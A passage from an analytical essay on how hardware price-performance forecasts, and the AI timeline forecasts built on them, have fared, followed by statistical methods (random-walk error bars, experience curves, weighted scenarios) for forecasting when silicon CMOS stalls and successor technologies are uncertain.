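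AI might relax the financial limits too. Epoch AI argues that the leading developers' compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. If world output doubled every four years, as the cost of a chip factory does under Rock's law, a factory's cost would stay a constant share of output.

This argument can be circular when the forecast is used to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Cheap computing in 2045 cannot explain why AI arrives in 2050 if the AI of 2050 was needed to make computing cheap. The argument is sound for the help that existing systems can give, and for forecasts of computing after advanced AI arrives. Faster research would also reach the physical limits sooner. If AI helped engineers double the efficiency of chips every year, the 207-fold gain left in CMOS would last less than eight years.

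## How have such forecasts turned out?

A forecaster can correctly predict how much computing a dollar will buy but name the wrong technology. An AI forecast based on a correct prediction of computing can still fail, because it also depends on how much computing AI needs. This section therefore scores each forecast separately on the amount of computing, the technology and the AI. So far, forecasters have mostly named the wrong technology, and their scores for the amount of computing depend heavily on which kind of calculation one counts.

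### Two formulas from 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom published two formulas that make unusually precise predictions for 2026. Both give price-performance, P, in millions of FLOP/s per dollar in the year t:

Ordinary computers: P = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 · (t − 2007) / 5.6)

Supercomputers: P = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008) / 3.7)

In the formula for ordinary computers, 5.6 is the number of years it took for a dollar to buy ten times as many instructions per second. The factor of 0.88 slows the growth slightly, because floating-point speed had not risen quite as fast. This formula gives a 970-fold gain by 2026, to about 2.3 billion FLOP/s per dollar, and the supercomputer formula gives a 73,000-fold gain, to about 750 billion.

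Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100 at about $26,000. Nvidia rates the chip's matrix units at 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which works out to about 2.6 billion operations a second per dollar. For low-precision arithmetic, the table uses the newer GB300, which Epoch AI estimates delivers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

| Arithmetic | Billions of operations a second per dollar | Formula for ordinary computers (2.3) | Formula for supercomputers (750) |
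|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (H100) | 2.6 | About right | 290 times too high |
| 16-bit (GB300) | 88 | 39 times too low | 9 times too high |
| 8-bit (GB300) | 180 | 80 times too low | 4 times too high |
| 4-bit (GB300) | 530 | 235 times too low | 1.4 times too high |

The comparison is rough. Sandberg and Bostrom used 2007 dollars, so correcting for inflation would raise the chips' figures by a little over half, but including the rest of the computer in the price would lower them.

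Sandberg and Bostrom's speed data came from Linpack, a test that solves systems of equations with 64-bit arithmetic. Measured in 64-bit operations, the formula for ordinary computers was almost exactly right and the one for supercomputers was nearly 300 times too high. For AI, which mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, the supercomputer formula was closer in every row. The result also depends on the chip, because Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit hardware from its newest AI chips to make room for low-precision arithmetic. Even if a GB300 cost only as much as an H100, it would provide only about 0.05 billion 64-bit operations a second per dollar, and the cautious formula would be almost 50 times too high.

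The success at 64 bits was also partly luck. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years around their 5.6-year estimate, so their forecast for 2026 could be anywhere from 0.2 billion to 140 billion. They also mentioned a debate about whether GPUs already provided a billion FLOP/s for about 20 cents. If so, a dollar spent on a GPU in 2008 bought over 2,000 times as much computing power as their formula gave for ordinary computers a year earlier, and the choice of hardware mattered more than the next 19 years of forecast progress.

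The supercomputer formula failed at 64 bits mostly because it counted growth in the size of supercomputers as an improvement in price-performance. Sandberg and Bostrom had almost no data on supercomputer prices, so they took the price of one machine, Roadrunner, and assumed that price-performance would grow as fast as the total speed of the world's top machines. But those machines were getting faster partly because each new one contained more processors, which added to its price.

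This error affected the dates for brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that $1 million would buy that much by 2042 at the earliest with ordinary computers, or 2019 with supercomputers. The 2019 date contains a second mistake, because they started from Roadrunner's speed without accounting for its price of about $100 million. For a budget of $1 million, their formula gives 2026. In 2026, $1 million of GB300s provides about 9 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations a second, or 5 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit ones, so even the corrected date was too early in every format.

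### Moravec's brain and Kurzweil's brain

Forecasters who compare computers with the brain have to estimate the speed of both. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected a computer that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

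If low-precision operations count, this was a very good forecast. At the GB300's price-performance, $1,000 buys about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴ at 8-bit.

Moravec's forecast was poor for general-purpose computers. *Rise of the Robots* gives a $1,600 laptop as its example of then-current hardware. The laptop performed more than 500 million instructions a second, or about 310 million per $1,000. Coyle and Hampton's 500-fold fall in the cost of running many tasks on CPUs would raise that to about 1.6 × 10¹¹ by 2022, about 600 times less than Moravec's target. Moravec knew that specialised and general-purpose computing were different. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had specialised chips that did the work of a computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, but its general-purpose speed was only about a billion instructions a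 second.

Kurzweil put the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. In 2026, $1,000 buys about 230 times less than that at 16-bit precision and nearly 40 times less at 4-bit precision. Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts differ this much in accuracy mainly because they set different targets for roughly the same date.

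Kurzweil (2007) also assumed faster growth than the industry achieved. He said in a talk that the price-performance of electronics had doubled every year for decades. Doubling annually from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 figure for ordinary computers would give 1.2 trillion FLOP/s per dollar in 2026, about 14 times the GB300's 16-bit figure and 470 times the H100's 64-bit figure.

Kurzweil forecast the speed of the fastest machines more accurately. In the same talk, he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Governments could reach that speed by paying for a larger machine, so this success is weaker evidence about the price of computing.

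### The technologies they expected

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to take over. In the 2007 talk, he called this a mainstream view and said that a carbon nanotube circuit would reach the market in 2008. As of 2026, nanotube circuits are still laboratory devices. Manufacturers do build chips upwards, but by stacking silicon, first in flash memory and perhaps from the 2030s in transistors.

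Kurzweil's forecast was therefore right about a direction of progress but wrong about the material. The material matters for price because a molecular technology that cheaply assembled a solid block of circuitry could have continued the old trend, whereas each added layer of silicon requires more processing steps.

As silicon transistors shrink, electrons begin to behave like waves and leak through barriers. Moravec pointed to single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which use this behaviour and work better as they get smaller. He expected that at about 10 nanometres they would work at room temperature and fit more than a thousand times as densely as the circuits of 1998. He also mentioned single-molecule switches and quantum computers. None of these technologies has replaced the silicon transistor.

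The argument behind Moravec's list has held up better than the list. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips were about three micrometres across, experienced engineers gave detailed reasons why progress would soon stop, citing the wavelength of light, stray impurities, heat and radiation. Research laboratories had found solutions years earlier, and the industry put them into production once it needed them. In 1996 similar articles predicted trouble at 0.1 micrometres. Moravec expected the industry to get past that too, and it did, mostly with better silicon. Engineers' lists of obstacles therefore seem to be a weak guide to when a technology will stop improving.

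### A forecast that excluded inventions

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, computer designers at Microsoft, made a more cautious forecast for the next 50 years. They excluded quantum computing, DNA breakthroughs and unforeseen inventions, but assumed some lucky advances in materials and tiny mechanical devices. They called it safe to predict that computers in 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997. If the 60% annual growth of the time continued, the gain would be 1.6⁵⁰, or about 10 billion-fold.

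The lower figure came from a two-stage calculation. An industry roadmap projected 450 times as many transistors on a chip by 2010. To reach a 100,000-fold improvement by 2047, computers would then have to improve only another 225-fold in 37 years, or 16% a year. Bell and Gray did not need to name a successor technology because they allowed for slower growth after 2010.

The forecast is for 2047, but its first 25 years can be roughly checked. Nordhaus's rate for the late 1990s and Coyle and Hampton's rates for 2000 to 2022 together give the improvement in computing per dollar over that period.

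| Path from 1997 | Gain by 2022 |
|---|---|
| 60% a year throughout | 127,000-fold |
| 60% a year to 2010, then 16% | 2,700-fold |
| Measured, if GPUs did half of all computing | 1,800-fold |
| Measured, CPUs only | 600-fold |
| Steady growth to 100,000-fold in 2047 | 320-fold |

Predictions from the old trend were already 70 to 210 times too high. Bell and Gray's cautious forecast for 2047 could still come true, but computing per dollar would have to improve by 17 to 23% a year from 2022 to 2047. By Coyle and Hampton's measure, GPUs improved at about 21% a year from 2015 to 2022 but CPUs at only about 3%, so the forecast was less safe than Bell and Gray thought.

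Bell and Gray had reasons for caution. In 1975 Bell accurately forecast that a $1 million computer would cost $8,000 in 1997. This 125-fold fall in price required computing power per dollar to grow by only 25% a year. His forecasts about software, such as speech recognition, had usually been too optimistic. Bell and Gray also noted that Charles Babbage foresaw digital computers but expected to build them from gears, and that Vannevar Bush foresaw linked documents but expected to store them by dry photography. They concluded that "our grasp of future technologies is probably completely wrong".

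### Cotra and the superforecasters

Two years after Cotra's report, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) answered similar questions. Only 31 or 32 of the 80 superforecasters answered each question relevant to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their median answers with Cotra's figures. The last column of the table gives Epoch AI's later estimates.

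| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 from 2025 | 4.1 from 2024 | 1.7 since 2023 |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $50 million in 2022; $400 million by early 2025 |
| Years for spending on it to double | 2.5 from 2025 | 8.4 from 2024 | 0.6 since 2020 |

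Cotra was closer on all four, although it will be a long time before the forecasts of long-run rates can be fully scored. The superforecasters' figure for operations per dollar was already too low by a factor of six a year before the date it was for. Part of the gap arose because the question was about a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. But some participants also used old data and forecast future prices that were higher than prices at the time. Before the tournament ended in October 2022, OpenAI had probably already spent more on training GPT-4, which it had not yet released, than the superforecasters forecast for 2024.

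The two groups' long-run disagreement bears more directly on successor technologies. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, it falls by a factor of about 1,000 between 2025 and 2050, compared with about 70 if it halves every 4.1 years. *XPT forecasts* attributes most of this difference to the groups' differing views on how likely new technologies, such as optical computing, were to cut prices substantially. Cotra considered the hardware forecast reasonably solid until about 2040 and much more doubtful after that. Prices since 2023 can't settle the disagreement, because chipmakers have not yet needed a successor technology.

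The price figure in the table also makes the original forecast look more accurate than it was, because it comes from Cotra's 2022 revision, which included three corrections. The A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip used in the 2020 report, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections multiply operations per dollar by 6 to 13. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that is equivalent to six to nine years of hardware progress, so a forecast with about the right growth rate can still be most of a decade late because of its starting point.

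The median date in Cotra's model moves from about 2050 to about 2090 with the superforecasters' median inputs. Spending accounts for more of that shift than any other input they supplied, including the price of compute.

### The input that went wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts of Cotra and Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data. Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research. Both forecasters were close on spending and on the growth of compute per dollar. But they expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3.

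The models projected that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap, and longer training runs, which the models left out, account for much of the rest. Over five years, the error about algorithms alone compounds to a factor of about 65.

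Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study of image-recognition programs by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test but not on such a broad goal. This adjustment explains about a third of the error. The rest came from using AlexNet as the test, since later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where engineers had not already made the easy improvements.

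Other estimates of the rate for language models are also high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 6 to 8 months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, similarly explained in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that better training methods let models reach a higher level with the same amount of compute or less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports McCandlish as saying that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with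 under 10²⁶ FLOP each.

At Cotra's price for 2025, 10²⁶ operations would cost $26 million, less than even the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, so the scores for spending, which rest on outside estimates, could change, though they probably would not reverse. The statement covers most Claude models, and the largest could have used more, as a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out. The tournament's question was also about the most expensive run by any company.

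Hardware still mattered, partly because many new algorithms help only when a developer has a lot of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a method improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst who measured the method at the larger scale would credit all of the fourfold gain to algorithms, although most of it would disappear without the extra compute. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If chips had stopped improving in 2020, algorithms would probably have improved more slowly too.

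### Did the predicted AI arrive?

Moravec's earliest dated forecast is the clearest case of computers reaching the predicted speed without coming close to human intelligence. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the 500th-fastest supercomputer performed about 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2008, and Roadrunner was about a hundred times faster.

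*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats 2010 as Moravec's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. This is somewhat unfair, because Moravec's book predicted that personal computers would reach the same computing power only around 2028. By 1998 he was arguing that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware.

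The forecast date for AI also kept changing, although the hardware forecasts did not have to be pushed back. *AI Futures* gives Moravec's 1999 forecast as 2040, while *Rise of the Robots* says that robot brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Grace (2015) reports that in 2009 Moravec expected AI to take another 20 to 30 years, which means 2029 to 2039.

*AI Futures* nevertheless concludes that such forecasts have a "surprisingly good track record", especially compared with what others expected at the time. Around 2000, both Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, forecast AGI for the late 2020s. Because AI has advanced so quickly, those dates look much more plausible in 2026 than they did for most of the intervening years.

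But the dates could turn out right even though the reasoning behind them was wrong. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed was 200 times Moravec's, so they can't both have identified the amount of computing that matters. Both also focused on the speed needed to run a mind, while developers of modern AI also use enormous amounts of computing for training. Moravec did anticipate separate training, on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own computer. Such a machine would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and would take about 32 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. AI companies bought far larger machines instead of waiting for that much computing to become cheap.

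Cotra's forecast erred in the opposite direction, putting transformative AI too late. In 2022, Cotra moved the median date from 2050 to 2040, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the original date no longer seems plausible. When Crox put recent data into Davidson's version of the model, the date moved to about 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms explains a little over half of that change. The rest came from a lower estimate of the compute needed for full automation, based on what AI systems could already do, so correcting the growth rates alone would not have moved the date as far.

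### A sceptical forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, rejected the assumption that a new technology would keep the trend going. Sanders had researched possible replacements for the silicon transistor, and he and Allyn-Feuer argued that AI in 2043 would almost certainly still run on semiconductor transistors. They therefore expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years, mostly through better chip design.

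That limit of a 100-fold gain in 15 years still allows a doubling every 2.3 years, slightly faster than Cotra's forecast of a 64-fold gain over the same period. Forecasters can therefore disagree about successor technologies and still expect similar hardware for the next decade or two. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, faster than the 36% a year needed to reach 100-fold by 2038. If the recent rate continued until then, the gain would be about 400-fold, well above the limit, but three years of data are too few to show whether it will.

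Their forecast for AI was far more pessimistic than their forecast for hardware. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each if the earlier ones happened, and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. They put the chance that running such an AI would cost less than $25 an hour at 16%. Even if a new computing technology raised that to 100%, the total would rise only to 2.5%, because the other nine, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding war, would still have to go well.

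This approach can go wrong when the steps are related. If AI speeds up research, for example, better algorithms, cheaper hardware and useful robots all become more likely together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this and acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result. Their forecast is also hard to score, because a single outcome would be little help in judging whether the right probability was 0.4% or, say, 5%. The arrival of transformative AGI by 2043 would be strong evidence against their forecast, but if it doesn't arrive, the 10% to 45% that the judges of their essay contest believed could also have been reasonable.

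### Forecasts that are still open

The AI forecasts of Kurzweil and Legg can be checked within about three years, and those of Cotra and of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in the 2040s. The tournament's price forecast runs to 2050. The results may not show whether future technologies will continue exponential growth, since advanced AI could arrive while silicon is still improving.

Bell and Gray's cautious forecast won't test the assumption about future technologies either, because silicon might be enough to meet the forecast. Computing per dollar has to improve between 55-fold and 170-fold from 2022 to 2047. Reaching an overall improvement of 10 billion-fold would require price-performance to almost double every year over that period, which is now very unlikely.

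The hardware forecasts that depend on a successor to CMOS are for later dates. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 10²² FLOP/s from ordinary computers in 2068, enough for a brain simulation that tracks electrical activity inside each neuron. That is about 260,000 times what the same money buys in 16-bit arithmetic on an H100. The earlier estimate of CMOS's limits allows a gain of only about 2,000-fold if the money must also cover electricity. Cotra's forecast passes the same limit in the 2050s.

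## How can the assumption be improved?

The easiest improvement is to check whether a forecast needs the assumption. Chips take years to plan and bring into production, so a forecast for 2030 depends mostly on chips that manufacturers have already planned, while a forecast for 2070 depends almost entirely on successors to CMOS.

### Which AI forecasts depend on successors?

Some recent forecasts end too soon for successor technologies to matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update followed an estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping. Any chip that matters in 2027 is already in production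 or on order, so news about carbon nanotubes could not change this forecast.

Longer forecasts depend only partly on successor technologies. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland estimated in December 2025 that AI had a 10% chance of fully automating coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median depended on existing and planned chips, while the 2085 date depended on hardware that nobody has built.

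Even if chips stopped improving completely, the effect would be modest at first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects effective compute, the product of better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms, to grow about tenfold a year. It estimates that hardware investment grows 2.5-fold a year and compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold, which leaves about 1.6-fold for better hardware and 2.5-fold for algorithms. If chips stopped improving but spending and algorithms kept the same pace, effective compute would still grow about sixfold a year. A 100,000-fold gain would then take a little over six years instead of five.

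Over several decades hardware matters much more, because spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year. A slowdown in spending could also delay AI long before silicon reaches its limits. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

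That result depends on assuming that better algorithms come from investment in compute, which rules out AI rapidly improving its own software without more chips. Lifland and colleagues think AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. The two forecasts differ mainly over what drives software progress, and a better forecast of chips would not resolve that disagreement.

### A trend with error bars

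To forecast beyond the planned chips, a forecaster can start by measuring how wrong trend forecasts usually are. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) did this for the prices of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer.

One improvement is to treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's price changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the price has no tendency to return to its old trend line after a bad year. The usual method of fitting a straight line instead treats each year's deviation as temporary.

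To test the method, Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts. They took six years of prices for a technology, forecast up to 20 years ahead, compared the forecasts with what happened, then moved forward a year and repeated the test. This gave 6,391 forecasts. The basic formula for the typical error, in natural logarithms, is

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the volatility, or the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of the price. The forecast looks τ years ahead and uses m past yearly changes. The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/m comes from measuring the average rate slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. (When m is small, the uncertainty in K itself widens the range further.)

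The real errors were larger than this formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with one extra number, which they set to match the hindcast errors. In the example below, the correction raises the predicted typical error by about a third.

The table assumes that price-performance has doubled every 2.5 years on average and that a forecaster has 20 yearly changes to work from. It uses a volatility of 0.24, Farmer and Lafond's figure for transistors. Technologies that improve faster tend to be more volatile, and the line Farmer and Lafond fitted across all 53 of their technologies gives almost the same volatility, 0.23, for this rate of improvement.

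| | 10 years ahead | 50 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| τ + τ²/m | 10 + 5 = 15 | 50 + 125 = 175 |
| Typical error, basic formula | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 24 |
| Typical error, corrected | Factor of 3.5 | Factor of 75 |
| Median forecast | 16-fold | 1,050,000-fold |
| Range within one typical error | 4.6-fold to 56-fold | 14,000-fold to 79 million-fold |

About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the ranges in the last row. Most of the error comes from future shocks over ten years, but from not knowing the true growth rate over fifty. Estimating that rate from 80 yearly changes instead of 20 would reduce the typical error at fifty years from a factor of 75 to about 19.

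A longer record improves a forecast only if the underlying rate has stayed the same. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail, which suggests that rates are fairly stable over such periods. A stable rate over 80 years is harder to believe. In Nordhaus's data, the time it took for the price of computing to fall tenfold ranged from 3.1 to 10.7 years, depending on the decade.

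### Why the error bars may be too narrow

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors come from technologies that succeeded. They began with 66, all developed enough to have a price, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but someone whose forecast relies on an unknown successor can't tell in advance whether it will improve, or even whether it will get far enough to have a price.

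The data also offer few chances to observe a new technology failing to replace an old one. Farmer and Lafond point out that their measured errors reflect sudden changes of trend in some of their price records. But a record of transistor prices can't show what happens when something has to replace the transistor.

Fifty years is also far beyond what they could test properly. Removing the 20-year limit barely changed the results, but hardly any of their records are long enough to test such forecasts. Every test more than 34 years ahead used the same data series, for American milk. The main tests also gave some evidence that progress beyond 11 years was slightly slower than forecast.

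If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years for 15 years and then stops improving because no successor technology arrives, the gain after 50 years is 64-fold instead of a million-fold. Under the random walk with 20 years of data, an outcome this bad has only a 1% to 2% chance. A forecaster who thinks a long stall is more likely than that has to add it to the model separately.

The method is more useful once a successor is on sale and has a price record. Farmer and Lafond show how to calculate the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another, by dividing the expected gap between their logarithmic prices by the combined uncertainty. Suppose again that CMOS has stalled and its successor starts with a hundredth of the computing per dollar. If the successor improves tenfold every five years, about the rate of computer memory in their data, it needs a decade to catch up. If it is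 also as volatile as memory was and has five years of recorded price changes, its chance of catching up is 50% within ten years, about 70% within 15 and about 80% within 20.

### Production instead of time

Another approach is to assume that progress depends on how much of a product the industry has made. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubled. This pattern is now called Wright's law, or the experience curve. The change in the logarithm of cost equals a constant, ω, times the change in the logarithm of cumulative production.

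Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time for 51 technologies, nearly all from Farmer and Lafond's set. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate. The comparison also favoured them, because the hindcasts used actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

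The two methods nearly agree because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. Cumulative production then also grows exponentially, and more smoothly, because adding up the years evens out yearly fluctuations. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, cost changes at the rate ω · r, so it follows an exponential trend in time. For transistors, ω was −0.849, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 44%. Cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.582 a year. Multiplying the two gives −0.494, close to the measured cost trend of −0.498.

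Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, and exponential extrapolation give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. At the old rates, transistors would become about 20,000 times cheaper over twenty more years. If yearly production stayed flat instead, cumulative production would rise only about 17-fold, and under Wright's law the cost would fall about 11-fold. Wright's law is therefore a useful check on any forecast in which spending on chips levels off but price-performance keeps improving at the old rate.

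It also shows that a successor would need a niche where early customers find it worth the extra cost, as transistors had in radios. Suppose again that the successor starts with a hundredth of CMOS's computing per dollar. If its costs fall with production as quickly as those of transistors did, cumulative production has to rise about 230-fold before it catches up with a stalled CMOS. If they fall by 23% per doubling of cumulative production, as they did for solar panels, production has to rise about 180,000-fold. Customers would have to buy all those units while CMOS is still cheaper.

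These figures depend on the assumption that making more of something causes it to get cheaper. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, since lower prices also lead people to buy more. They cite research on technologies that improved considerably with little production. They also warn that their data are likely to have a "strong sample bias", because earlier researchers chose the products to illustrate experience curves.

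### Scenarios with delays and probabilities

Neither method says when CMOS will stall or what will follow it. A forecaster can put those guesses into the formula:

P(t) = P₀ · 2^(T/d₁) · s · 2^((t − T − L)/d₂)

In a more general model, CMOS's price-performance starts at P₀, doubles every d₁ years and stalls after T years. A successor goes on sale L years after the stall with a fraction s of CMOS's price-performance, then doubles every d₂ years. Buyers stay with CMOS until the successor overtakes it, so price-performance remains at P₀ · 2^(T/d₁) until then. The continuation assumption is the special case in which L = 0, s = 1 and d₂ = d₁.

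For example, suppose CMOS and its successor both double computing power every 3.5 years, CMOS stalls after 15 years, and the successor arrives ten years later at a tenth of CMOS's level. After fifty years, computing power will have grown about 280-fold, compared with 20,000-fold if growth had been uninterrupted. The delay accounts for a factor of 7 of the difference and the low starting level for a factor of 10.

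The next step is to assign a probability to each of several such futures. The weights in this table are illustrative, although the 20% for fast growth happens to match Barnett's odds.

| Scenario over 50 years | Weight | Gain | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 20% | 1,050,000-fold | 210,000 |
| Doubling every 3.5 years | 50% | 20,000-fold | 10,000 |
| Doubling every 3.5 years, stopping after 15 years | 30% | 20-fold | 6 |

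The median gain is about 20,000-fold. The mean is about 220,000-fold, almost the same as with Barnett's odds, because the fast scenario again accounts for more than 95% of it.

The median and the mean can each hide a large change in the forecast. If the chance of a stall rises from 30% to 51% and the chance of the middle scenario falls by the same amount, the median drops from 20,000-fold to 20-fold, but the mean drops by only 2%. If half of the weight on fast growth moves to the middle scenario, the mean nearly halves, but the median stays the same. Publishing the scenarios and their weights is therefore better than publishing either average alone. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median price partly because the mean also depends on the estimated volatility, and because uncertainty about the growth rate makes the mean grow extremely large at long horizons.

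To predict a date, the forecaster should calculate the year for each scenario before applying the weights. If a project needs computing to become 1,000 times cheaper, it will become affordable after 25 years in the fast scenario, after 35 in the middle one, and never in the stalled one. The chance that it is affordable is then 20% after 25 years and 70% after 35, and it stays at 70% unless growth resumes. Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation's development used a similar calculation with thousands of random futures.

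The weights also include an implicit assumption about successors to CMOS. Physics and electricity prices seem to limit CMOS to a 2,000-fold gain, and both scenarios without a stall pass that limit, after roughly 27 and 38 years. Accepting the limit and these weights therefore implies a 70% chance that a successor will arrive and keep up the pace.

### How likely is a successful successor?

Whether 70% is reasonable depends partly on how the forecaster divides up the problem. Take for granted that some successor is physically possible. The other five claims in the continuation assumption, from arriving in time to speeding up the relevant work, still have to hold. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is

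0.8⁵ = 33%

Each step looks likely, but the whole is not. To reach 70%, every step would need a chance of about 93%.

Now suppose that there are five candidate technologies and that each has only a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Here each candidate technology will probably fail, but at least one is still likely to succeed. A forecaster can be too pessimistic by considering only the steps that must go right for one technology, or too optimistic by judging each step "likely" without estimating the chance that all of them go right.

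In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland describes a similar trade-off in writing *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future of AI. He says vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but working through a specific one is useful even if it is unlikely. "Some technology will continue the trend" is about as vague as a hardware forecast can be, so it is more likely to be true than any forecast that names the technology, but much harder to check in advance.

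Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful. The five steps tend to succeed or fail together. A successor that works early attracts money, which makes adoption and rapid improvement more likely. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each step has a 95% chance of success in good conditions and 65% in bad ones. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all five succeed rises from 33% to 44%. Multiplying the probabilities is exact if each one is estimated given that the earlier steps succeeded, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended with theirs, but it is hard to fully imagine those successes when estimating the later probabilities.

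The candidates can also fail together. Most of them need better memory, cheaper wiring or an expensive factory, and a fall in demand for chips would hurt them all. If five candidates each have an independent 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. If there is instead a 50% chance that a shared obstacle stops them all, and each has an independent 40% chance otherwise, each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46%. Competition for research money has the opposite effect, because one candidate's success may cause another to fail.

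A better calculation separates the steps that all candidate technologies share from those that differ between them. If five candidates each had an independent 33% chance of passing all five steps, the chance that at least one would succeed is 86%. But if two of the steps, such as having a large enough market and workloads that can use the gains, are the same for every candidate, and the chance of passing both is 64%, then the overall chance of success cannot exceed 64%, however many candidates there are.

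### Roadmaps of the form "if this, then that"

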